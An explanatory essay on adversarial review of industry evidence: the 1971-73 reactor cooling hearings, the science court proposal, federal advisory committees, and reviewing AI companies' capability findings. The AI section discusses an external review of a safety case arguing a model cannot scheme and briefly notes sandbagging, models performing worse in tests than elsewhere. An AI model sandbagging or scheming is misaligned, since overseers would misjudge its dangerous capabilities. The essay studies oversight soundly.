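# Adversarial expert review of industry evidence: science courts, Team B exercises, advisory committees and AI capability findings

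## Why regulators set experts against each other

In adversarial review, an authority assigns or allows experts to contest a claim before someone else, who judges the claim or decides what to do about it. Courts work this way, but regulators such as drug and aviation agencies usually have their own staff check what a company submits, then decide. Several times since the early 1970s, though, American officials have tried something closer to a contest, over the emergency cooling of nuclear reactors, Soviet military strategy, new drugs and climate science. More recently, researchers have proposed adversarial review of AI companies' reports about the dangerous abilities of their models.

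### Why the evidence comes from the company

Many safety laws, with good reason, require the maker of a risky product to show that it is safe before selling it. The United States made drug approval before sale compulsory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes. But the maker also chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. The regulator then bases its decision on industry-supplied evidence, meaning tests, data or analyses that the company produced or paid for.

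The company owns the product and the raw data and employs most of the people who understand either, so it is hard for a regulator to redo the company's work. AI is an extreme case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders often know none of it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so no university will build a second one to check the first. The leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator needs to know an internal system's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but has no power to demand that information until it has done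 so.

Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in self-testing, neither of which requires anyone to lie. A company may fail to foresee what its product will do in the world. Managers with a release date to meet can also press a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what too much self-certification can lead to.

### What peer review and consensus panels leave untested

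Peer review may not give a regulator an independent check on industry evidence, because a product's developer may have written the reviewed studies. This problem arose in American criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Defendants have repeatedly asked to see its source code. In 2015 a California appeals court refused, partly because peer-reviewed studies had already validated the program. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court looked at who had written the studies. The program's developer was the author of six of the seven, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) counts 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over this code, and in 21 of them the courts declined to order disclosure.

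The journals' referees may have done their job well. A referee reads a manuscript and judges whether the method is sound and the conclusions follow, but doesn't normally open the code or run the program on fresh samples. Cen and colleagues give an example of what this can miss. FST, a DNA program built on the same method, left out weakly informative stretches of DNA, which was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have spotted the omission from the documentation. Auditors found it in the source code, which they had only because a federal court had ordered its release.

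Consensus panels have a different weakness. Members look for wording they can all sign, so a doubt held by one member tends to be softened or dropped. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams censor their own doubts and collectively explain away warnings. Even a panel that includes a skeptic may have nobody whose job is to argue against the draft.

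Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the document for three months, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports their findings. One premise of the safety case was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which the company inferred that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to do so. The safety case labeled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modeling and no worked examples. They offered two counterexamples: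 the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which hit 8.5 million Windows machines, and a bad software deployment in 2012 that sent more than four million stray orders into the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million.

These examples don't obviously defeat the premise. Both were accidents, and Google DeepMind could answer that a saboteur who wants a particular disaster has a harder task than a firm that causes one by accident. The company was able to comment on a draft of the review, but there was no hearing where it could argue the point and no one to rule on it.

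### Six questions for comparing the designs

A complete adversarial review therefore needs more than a critic. The designs that governments have tried or considered differ on six points:

1. **Who brings the challenge?** It may be an opponent with interests of its own, a team that officials picked for its views, or a counter-expert, meaning an expert with no stake in the company who examines its evidence in order to find faults.
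2. **Who judges?** Scientists, a hearing board, the head of an agency and the general public have all been candidates. A judge who knows the field well probably has friends and opinions in it, and a judge who doesn't is easier to mislead.
3. **What evidence do both sides see?** Challengers who get only the company's write-up can attack its reasoning. To find a mistake like the one in FST they need the thing itself.
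4. **Can each side cross-examine the other's witnesses?** A written reply can skip the awkward part of a question. A witness in the room faces a follow-up. Cross-examination is also slow, and it rewards people who are good at it.
5. **What does the public get to read?** This may be a full transcript, a vote, a summary with passages blacked out, or nothing.
6. **Does the result bind anyone?** At one end a ruling settles the matter, at the other the agency may ignore the advice, and in between lies a duty to answer the challenge in writing.

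Journal peer review does poorly on this grid as a check on industry. An editor picks the referees and makes the decision, the referees work from a manuscript, and nobody questions the authors aloud. The reports usually stay private, and the outcome binds only the journal. The Google DeepMind review did better at making its findings public, but the reviewers worked from public documents, had no judge, and could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release the model.

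*Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for AI, would have a third-party team write a "risk case" against the system. The regulator would read it alongside the company's safety case, ideally with several rounds of reply and in-person discussion. The regulator could also fund the critics, so that experts put at least as much effort into arguing against the system as for it. The proposal models the discussion on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, standing panels of outside experts who question evidence in public and whose votes do not bind the agency.

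### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

For panels like that one, a statute settles some of the six questions in advance. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers, roughly, any group that the President or a federal agency sets up or controls to get advice and that has at least one member from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, trace it to worries in Congress that such committees had proliferated and worked without consistency or transparency. A committee under the Act must announce its meetings, generally hold them in the open, and make its records available to the public. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. Its advice is not binding, and a federal official makes the final decision. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent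 committee falls outside the Act, which leaves a way around the openness rules. Balance has also been hard to enforce. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2004 that many agencies did not systematically collect the information needed to judge a candidate's point of view, such as earlier public statements on the matter under review. Even good balance does not make a committee adversarial, because the Act does not give any member the task of contesting the evidence.

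### What an AI capability finding is

A capability finding is a statement, based on tests, that an AI model can or cannot do something dangerous. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes two such levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at the "High" level requires security controls and safeguards, and at the "Critical" level the company halts further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

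A capability finding is a factual claim that experts can test and dispute. Setting the threshold means deciding how much danger to accept, and technical experts have no special authority over that decision. The two are easy to confuse because companies often word their thresholds loosely. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and deciding whether a test score meets that description takes judgment as well as measurement. In 2025 some developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution without a firm finding, saying they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

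One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something. A finding that it cannot is also a claim about attempts nobody made, so it depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. Suppose a company reports that its model cannot break into a hospital's computer network, because the model failed in all forty of its one-hour tries at a practice network. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time will still fail forty times in a row in about one in twenty such tests (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05), and a 7 percent success rate would be enough for a criminal who can run the model a thousand times. Suppose a counter-expert then lets the same model keep notes and work for eight hours, and it gets in on nine of forty tries. The company's result would then apply only to one-hour tries without notes, although the company reported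 it as a limit on the model's ability.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) documents a gap of this kind on a harmless task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, the score rose to 38.3 percent. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

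OpenAI had a reason to look for faults in the test harness, since a low score on a well-known test reflects badly on its product. When the test measures a dangerous capability, a low score removes an obstacle to release, so the same staff have much less reason to suspect the harness. That difference in motive is probably the best argument for having a counter-expert review findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

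A model's score also depends on the harness used to test it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a newer model scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in one that uses OpenAI's own memory-management features. With reasoning effort set low, the model scored 17.5 percent in the standard harness. ARC Prize treats the standard result as a comparison of models under identical, minimal conditions, and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. For a dangerous ability, the second measure seems more relevant, because an attacker need not use a neutral harness.

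Gaps this wide may not be typical, but there is other evidence that elicitation matters a great deal. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that differences in elicitation changed results far more than differences between model versions on certain tasks where the model acts in many steps. Specialists also can't always tell whether a model lacks an ability or was set up poorly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger computing budgets helped little on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and leaves open whether the models lacked the knowledge, the software suited the task badly, or the automated grading had hit its ceiling. Models can also perform worse in tests than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.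 Tests can overstate ability too. For example, multiple-choice tests can let a model reach correct answers by shortcuts, and a company should be free to contest a "can do it" finding on that ground.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that this kind of oversight relies on rival experts, expert consensus and an institutional track record, none of which exists at the capability level of the most advanced AI. The objection looks too strong for definitions and reasoning, given what six part-time outsiders found in Google DeepMind's published document. It has more force for elicitation, because a challenger needs access to the model and time to work on it, and Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have.

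A review team charged with finding underestimated dangers tends to overestimate them (worst-case drift). Companies and their allies can use the same right to challenge evidence to deliberately exaggerate scientific uncertainty and so delay or defeat regulation (manufactured doubt).

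## The reactor cooling hearings of 1971–1973

In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and licensed nuclear power, opened a public hearing on whether the emergency cooling in American reactors would work. The agency's staff, the reactor manufacturers, the electric utilities and a coalition of citizens' groups could all question one another's witnesses. According to *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), no earlier public hearing had let outsiders examine the AEC's safety policy. Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate, and Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had themselves led the technical attack on the AEC's position.

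### What the emergency cooling had to do

A large reactor of the time held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding. The tubes are made of a zirconium alloy, and the water flowing between them keeps them at about 600°F. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water escapes. The chain reaction then stops because it needs the water to slow its neutrons, but radioactive decay in the fuel continues and at first produces about 5 percent of the reactor's full power. A plant that supplies a billion watts of electricity makes roughly three billion watts of heat, so its decay heat starts at about 150 million watts.

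Leeper (1973), in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, describes the expected course of the accident. Charles Leeper ran Aerojet Nuclear, the AEC's main contractor for safety tests on these reactors. Three of the four American manufacturers built pressurized-water reactors. In this type, the pressure collapses within seconds while steam and droplets rush out of the break. Tanks of pressurized water then empty into the supply pipes. Some of this emergency water may also escape through the break. The rest fills the bottom of the reactor vessel and rises through the fuel, boiling as it goes. The steam must pass through the steam generator and a pump to escape, and this resistance slows the incoming water.

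The delay matters because hot zirconium alloy cladding reacts with steam and turns brittle, and a sudden flood of cooler water puts it under great stress. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) explains that brittle cladding can break into small pieces. A core full of debris is much harder to cool, and without enough cooling the fuel begins to melt within minutes. An emergency system therefore has to limit both how hot the cladding gets and how long it stays hot.

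The manufacturers and the AEC ran computer codes, programs that calculate temperatures, pressures and flows during the accident, because no one would break the main pipe of a working power plant as a test. They checked parts of those codes against smaller experiments. In the FLECHT series, engineers sent water up through full-length, electrically heated rods and measured how fast it cooled them. Engineers also planned to put LOFT, a 55-megawatt test reactor in Idaho, through real loss-of-coolant accidents, but by the summer of 1973 it had not yet run one.

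The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's standing panel of outside experts, had been asking for more safety research since 1966. The journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that from 1965 through 1968 the AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million, or 8.5 percent, of the money Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research.

### The Idaho tests and the interim criteria

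In November and December 1970, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small rig with a nine-inch core of electrically heated rods. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency water. The computer codes had predicted that this water would cool the core, but the escaping steam swept the water out through the break.

The rig was too unlike a power plant to show that a real emergency system would fail. But its results cast doubt on the codes, which had predicted the rig's behavior incorrectly and were the main evidence that the real systems would work. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account from the time that is sympathetic to the critics, makes this distinction carefully.

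Utilities had tens of billions of dollars tied up in new reactors, and each month of delay cost them millions. An AEC task force drafted a set of Interim Acceptance Criteria within weeks, and the five Commissioners who headed the agency adopted it on June 29, 1971, without a hearing. A company had to show by calculation that its plant would meet four conditions after a pipe break:

- The cladding would get no hotter than 2,300°F.
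- No more than 1 percent of all the cladding in the reactor would react with water or steam.
- The core would keep a shape that water could cool, and the cladding would not become so brittle that it failed when the water arrived.
- The system would go on removing heat for as long as the fuel required.

Every reactor then running or awaiting a license could meet the criteria. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted them for interim use only. In its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972), the committee judged some provisions clearly conservative, meaning they erred toward predicting a worse accident, but said others might not be.

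The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at MIT in 1969, had meanwhile joined the licensing case for the Pilgrim plant south of Boston. In October 1971 it published a critique of the criteria. The codes assumed the core would keep its shape, but researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, had seen fuel rods swell and burst hundreds of degrees below the 2,300°F limit. Swollen rods leave less room for water. The AEC had canceled funding for those experiments in June. Kendall used the Oak Ridge data to estimate that about 85 percent of the rods could block 70 to 100 percent of a cooling channel. Donald Trauger, an associate director of the laboratory, told AEC headquarters that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

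On November 26, 1971, the AEC ordered a national hearing on whether to keep or change the interim criteria. The order also took the dispute out of the cases about individual plants. The board hearing the Pilgrim case ruled that the Union's challenges to the criteria were now moot, as the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974) recounts. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.)

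### Seven parties and a board of three

The seven main participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four manufacturers (Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering), a consortium of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists did the coalition's technical work, and the lawyer Myron Cherry led much of its questioning.

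The AEC appointed all three members of the hearing board, two of whom sat on its licensing boards. Ford and Kendall describe the board as "composed of AEC employees", but the third member, Lawrence Quarles, was dean of engineering at the University of Virginia. The board only ran the hearing and compiled the record. The Commissioners would make the decision, judging a policy that their own agency had issued.

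The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) describes the procedure as an experiment that added some features of a trial to ordinary rulemaking. Participants could question each other's witnesses and demand the documents on which a witness relied, but nobody could subpoena people or documents. The Commission promised to base its decision on the record. The hearing assumed that a pipe had broken, so the board ruled out questions about what might break one and how likely that was. By April 1973 the hearing had been in session for 122 days, and the transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages. The citizens' groups had spent over 50 of those days questioning other parties' witnesses.

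They also had the AEC's internal memoranda. The staff's statement describes the Commission as releasing these at its own discretion, but *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* reports that the agency released them after the coalition threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Cherry received more papers by mail in unmarked envelopes.

### What the questioning brought out

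In one memorandum, dated June 1, 1971, Morris Rosen and his deputy Robert Colmar told the task force that the codes could not predict the cooling system's performance well enough to provide "a clear basis for licensing". The Commissioners adopted the interim criteria four weeks later. Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that reviewed system performance, later gave the hearing an eighty-page critique. Colmar favored running reactors at reduced power until better experiments were available.

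Cherry asked whether any member of the task force could not personally support its official testimony, and Norman Lauben raised his hand. Lauben explained that one quantity in the codes might be 20 percent lower than assumed. Other witnesses had said an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. With the lower value, a system that passed the interim criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Stephen Hanauer, who chaired the task force, disagreed. Cherry then asked Hanauer whether he or Lauben understood that area better, and Hanauer said Lauben did.

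The Oak Ridge witnesses testified next. P. L. Rittenhouse, whose fuel rod experiments the AEC had stopped, had submitted mild written testimony, but on the stand he sharply criticized the criteria and said that many colleagues shared his concerns. When the questioner asked him to back this up, he read out 28 names. Curtis Haire, who managed the Idaho safety program for Aerojet, testified that AEC headquarters had made his staff cut almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real cooling systems. Milton Shaw, whose division of the AEC both developed new reactors and paid for the safety research, accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice as keeping speculation out of official reports.

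Ford also questioned Shaw, who had testified that the criteria were adequate and that he had written his testimony himself. Shaw could not say whether a heat-transfer formula central to the criteria applied to steady or changing conditions, and he could not name any document he had consulted.

Lauben's evidence is probably the most useful from these exchanges, since he named a quantity, the size of its possible error, and the consequence. Rittenhouse's list shows that doubts were common among specialists but not which doubts they had. Shaw's performance made the best newspaper story and was a good reason to give his testimony little weight, but it has no bearing on whether the water would have reached the fuel.

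The Advisory Committee did not appear at the hearings. The AEC ruled that the committee would answer only written questions, and the coalition submitted 86. The board allowed fifteen, plus three more with conditions, and the committee answered seventeen. The replies from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) still helped the critics. The committee wrote that the approved codes did not always overestimate the cladding temperature, and that nobody had meaningfully measured how conservative the codes were. It called one assumption about water flow past the hottest rods arbitrary. Asked which parts of the codes lacked proof that they were conservative, it listed more than a dozen, including decay heat, the flow through the break and the speed at which water refills the core. It nonetheless wrote that there was reasonable assurance that reactors of current design could run without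 undue risk if the interim criteria and the other applicable design and evaluation criteria were used appropriately.

The written format let the committee choose its words, and the critics could not follow up. It also produced a clear technical list, which neither side had produced in weeks of oral questioning.

In August 1972 the industry questioned Kendall and Ford, who had filed 300 pages of testimony. Kendall's questioning lasted nearly two weeks. Westinghouse's lawyer announced that he would test Kendall on 24 technical disciplines but stopped after two. When the lawyer asked sarcastically whether anybody knew more than Kendall and Ford about any area of emergency cooling, both men readily deferred to the engineers who had spent their careers on it. Kendall said the trouble was that the experts at Oak Ridge "are not heard", whereas he and Ford could speak relatively freely.

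He had some grounds for this. Rosen had lost his post in early January 1972 and received an advisory one. Haire lost the safety program after he testified, though his superiors denied that this was a reprisal. Much of the critics' contribution came from reading documents closely and publicly questioning specialists about what they had already written privately. The work still cost about $200,000, and Kendall and Ford raised a substantial part of it themselves.

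### Interim and final limits

In their closing statements, three of the manufacturers asked the AEC to loosen the interim criteria, while General Electric was willing to accept them unchanged. Kendall and Ford argued that too little was known about emergency cooling to justify licensing any water-cooled reactor. The regulatory staff proposed somewhat stricter rules in April 1973, and the Commissioners essentially adopted them on December 28. The last two rows of the table follow the staff's proposal.

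| | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation at the worst point of the cladding | No separate number | 17 percent of the wall thickness |
| Share of all cladding that reacts with water or steam | 1 percent | 1 percent, restated as a limit on hydrogen |
| Shape of the core | Coolable, with cladding that survives the arrival of water | Coolable |
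| Long-term cooling | Required | Required |
| Swelling and bursting of fuel rods | No explicit requirement | Codes must include the effects wherever they predict swelling |
| Water flow past the hottest rods (pressurized-water reactors) | Average flow multiplied by 0.8 | A more realistic calculation for the hot region |

Hache and Chung use the hearing record to reconstruct how the two new numbers were derived from experiments on brittleness. Hobson, a researcher at Oak Ridge, oxidized cladding tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. Oak Ridge proposed that oxidized cladding should still have some flexibility at about 275°F, roughly the temperature of boiling water in the reactor during refilling. Hobson's slowly crushed rings lost all flexibility at that temperature once the oxide and the brittle metal beneath it made up 44 percent of the original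 wall.

The staff first proposed that figure as the limit, then replaced it with a simpler rule that no more than 17 percent of the wall may react with steam, as calculated with a standard equation. Cladding reaches the 17 percent limit before the 44 percent one, so the simpler rule is also stricter. Hobson's relation held only for cladding that had stayed below 2,200°F, so the oxidation limit depends on the temperature limit.

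In other tests, hot tubes in much worse condition survived a sudden flood of water, which suggested that the Commissioners could have been more lenient. The Commissioners called these results reassuring but would not base a license on them, because nobody knew exactly what forces would act on the rods inside a damaged core.

The AEC might have set similar limits without a hearing. Its interim policy had already said that new experiments might lead to a different temperature limit, and the staff pointed out that the policy had anticipated a combined limit on temperature and oxidation. The changes to the codes are easier to trace to the challenge. The critics had argued since 1971 that swollen rods would obstruct the water, and the final rule required the codes to account for this. The Advisory Committee, answering a question from the coalition, had called the 0.8 factor arbitrary, and the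 factor was dropped. Kendall nevertheless dismissed the changes as largely "cosmetic", since they did not supply the missing experiments.

### Who was right about what

*Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness* (Finlayson, 1975), an outside review from the California Institute of Technology, examined the testimony from all sides. The National Science Foundation partly supported the work, and people from General Electric, Westinghouse and the AEC commented on a draft, as did Ford and Kendall. Finlayson counted fifteen parameters that the Advisory Committee had named as unproven, and he reviewed essentially all of them in detail to assess how much each uncertainty mattered.

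Finlayson put the most emphasis on how fast water refills the core. Trapped steam slows the refilling, and in January 1972 the Advisory Committee had singled out design changes that would remove this problem as particularly important. He recommended more conservative criteria, especially a minimum rate of heat removal during refilling, along with large-scale tests and design improvements. On these points he was closer to the critics than to the manufacturers, who had wanted looser rules.

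The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took a similar position on design. In its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), the committee found the staff's proposal acceptable but wanted new plants to have significantly better cooling systems, whether or not existing designs met the criteria. It also complained that manufacturers' proprietary claims were holding back the technical work.

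Later experiments mostly supported the final limits. In the early 1980s Uetsuka and colleagues in Japan held oxidized tubes fixed at both ends as they cooled, to imitate rods that cannot shrink freely. Hache and Chung judge the 17 percent limit adequate for such tubes, while free-standing tubes had a large margin. The Commissioners were therefore right not to rely on tests of free-standing tubes. In the French test Phebus 219, a rod broke up after only about 16 percent of its wall had reacted, but it had reached about 1,330°C, well above what either set of criteria allowed.

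Finding out how conservative the required codes were took much longer. Kessler and Fader (1977) noted that the codes were meant to give an upper bound and that there was still no measure of how conservative they were, as the Advisory Committee had said five years earlier. The EPRI Journal (1986), the magazine of the utilities' research institute, reported that ten years of research had shown the traditional assumptions to be "overly conservative". The utilities stood to gain from that conclusion, but the regulator's own research also supported it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis* concluded that engineers could now estimate the performance of emergency cooling realistically and quantify the uncertainty.

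In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, changed the rule accordingly. Companies could replace the required series of cautious assumptions with a realistic calculation and a stated uncertainty, but the limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent stayed the same.

So the defenders seem to have been right that the systems had a safety margin, at least for the accident and the fuel that the hearing considered. The critics claimed that the AEC could not know this in 1972, and the later record supports them, since quantifying the margin took more than a decade of the kind of research they had called for. Their demand to stop licensing is harder to assess, because it depends on how much risk a country should accept while it waits for experiments, and the hearing had excluded discussion of how likely a pipe break was.

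The limits have since come into question because utilities now keep fuel in the reactor longer. The cladding absorbs hydrogen in use, which makes it brittle at lower levels of oxidation, and the participants in 1973 did not examine this effect closely. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting transcript (2008), an official says that the staff had begun work on revising the oxidation limit a decade earlier. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026) write in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* that experimenters testing such fuel heated it by 5°C per second, a rate that comes from early embrittlement studies and does not match a real accident. The existing data may therefore not apply to every loss-of-coolant accident.

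### The plants that kept running

The AEC kept licensing reactors during the hearing. Pilgrim received its operating license on September 15, 1972. That autumn, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, the agency told its local boards to set the cooling question aside and proceed with seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the national hearing mainly to keep the issue out of local cases until the plants were running.

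In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop the operation of twenty plants licensed under the interim criteria, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) records. After a district court dismissed the case, the plaintiffs petitioned the AEC to shut the plants or cut their power. The AEC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The judges reasoned that an agency could never safely hold a hearing on better rules if it had to close plants whenever a witness criticized the current ones. They also noted that the "vast majority" of witnesses had found the interim criteria adequate for continued use.

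That count is weaker evidence than it sounds because six of the seven parties supported the interim criteria, at least as a temporary measure, and those six supplied most of the witnesses. The court decided only whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily, not who was right about the cooling. It gave the agency extra latitude because the petitioners wanted emergency relief and had not taken part in the hearing.

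The critics' complaint about independence is strongest on whether plants could run while the rules were being decided. That question had the most money at stake, and the AEC answered it before hearing the evidence. The Commissioners showed some independence on the technical limits, where they rejected the manufacturers' request for looser rules.

### The break-up of the AEC

The hearing had its quickest effect inside the agency. In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw's division, and a few weeks later she demanded and got his resignation. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, Oak Ridge's home state, had proposed much the same reorganization a year earlier without success, and the previous chairman, James Schlesinger, had defended Shaw throughout. The change of chairman clearly mattered as well as the testimony.

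Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving its regulatory work to the NRC and its research to a new energy agency. The hearing's role is less certain. President Nixon wanted the new agency as part of a large increase in energy research, and Congress might have divided the AEC for that reason alone. Critics had also objected for years to one agency both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The hearing gave them sworn testimony about this conflict, including a safety program manager's account of how the office in charge of building reactors had edited his reports.

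## The science court proposal and the attempts to use it

In the reactor cooling hearing, lawyers questioned engineers, and the agency that had written the disputed rules decided whether they were good enough. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who headed the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, had proposed in 1967 that scientists instead argue a disputed fact before other scientists, who would rule on the fact and leave the policy to elected officials. Journalists later called this a science court. Nobody ran the full procedure on a major public dispute, but the governor of Minnesota tried to start a science court over a power line, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held something close to one over the sweetener aspartame.

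### From a 1967 article to a White House task force

Kantrowitz was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, which depend partly on science and partly on political or moral choices, and which officials have to make before scientists agree. Officials usually got their advice from committees of scientists. Jurs (2010) reports in *Science Court*, a legal history of the idea, that Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because members often arrived with their minds made up and did not have to account for their advice in public. He wanted officials to separate the scientific part of a decision from the rest, have different people argue and judge, and publish the judges' findings.

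The 1967 article attracted little notice. In 1975 Kantrowitz published a fuller version in which the advocates could cross-examine each other and a permanent group of distinguished people would devote themselves to judging scientific disputes. By then Allan Mazur, a sociologist with degrees in physics and engineering, had independently published much the same idea. Mazur had studied disputes over nuclear power and water fluoridation and noticed that the opposing experts mostly talked past each other. In *The Science Court* (1993), his memoir of the episode, Mazur acknowledges that Kantrowitz had the idea first and says that they differed mainly in fervor.

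In early 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force to work out the details, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. The task force published an interim report in the journal *Science* that August.

### The procedure of 1976

The task force planned a series of trial cases and expected to revise the rules as it went. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, quotes the main passages of its report. With the details that Jurs and Mazur add, the procedure runs as follows:

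1. A government body facing a decision picks an issue on which experts disagree about the facts. The task force wanted the National Science Foundation to pay for the first case.
2. The court invites interested groups to apply to argue each side, and chooses between them much as an agency chooses a contractor. The winners are the case managers.
3. Scientific agencies jointly choose the judges, who must be established experts in a field next to the disputed one and have no evident bias. A referee, who is a scientist with a lawyer to advise him, keeps order.
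4. Each side submits written statements of fact with supporting documents. The other side accepts or challenges each statement.
5. The referee tries to settle the challenged statements, often by persuading the two sides to reword them.
6. The remaining disagreements go to a public hearing, where each case manager may cross-examine the other's case in front of the judges.
7. The judges publish a report. It lists the statements that nobody challenged, gives a finding on each disputed statement where the evidence allows one, and identifies the points where it does not. The judges may suggest research that would settle an open point, but may not recommend a policy.

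In a case about a nuclear plant, for instance, the judges could rule on how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause each year among the people living nearby, but not on how many cancers would be acceptable in exchange for the electricity.

The fourth step was new, and Mazur thinks it the most important addition to the earlier plans. Opposing experts seldom write down what they agree on, so the procedure would have produced a useful record of agreement before anyone testified. The task force was modest about the last step, writing that it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" and hoped only to give urgent decisions a defensible technical basis.

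About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the proposal at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Kantrowitz thought most people there had endorsed it, while a reporter for *Nature* thought nothing had really been decided. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the best-known critic and ended up supporting a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organizations also supported a trial run, and both presidential candidates had endorsed the principle during the campaign.

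Jimmy Carter then took office, and his science staff had other priorities. Kantrowitz later said that Washington's politicians and scientists both professed to see the need for new procedures, but would not help create an institution that might be hard to control. Late in 1977 the regulatory scholar James Miller wrote that he knew of no agency that had acted on the task force's recommendation. In *Regulators and Experts*, Miller suggested a more modest reform, in which agencies would keep their existing hearings but let experts cross-examine other experts instead of leaving this to lawyers. More than half of the 22 federal agencies he surveyed did not allow this, and only the International Trade Commission did it often.

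### Whether facts can be separated from values

Several critics thought the plan failed at its first step, choosing the factual questions. Barry Casper, a physicist at Carleton College in Minnesota, argued that deciding which factual questions are significant generally depends on political and moral judgments. He also thought that a ruling on the facts alone would leave out whatever had made people care about them. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin took a similar view, and many later writers treated the point as settled. Field quotes a 1993 report from Vice President Gore's review of government that attributed the science court's failure largely to doubts that scientific and policy issues can be separated.

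Kantrowitz held that the judges could stay out of policy if they were careful enough. Mazur grants that all human discourse involves some evaluation, but says that a science court can tolerate values that both sides share and values too subtle to affect a practical decision. In his view, the court has to remove only the blatant policy preferences that lead supporters and opponents of a project to report different facts.

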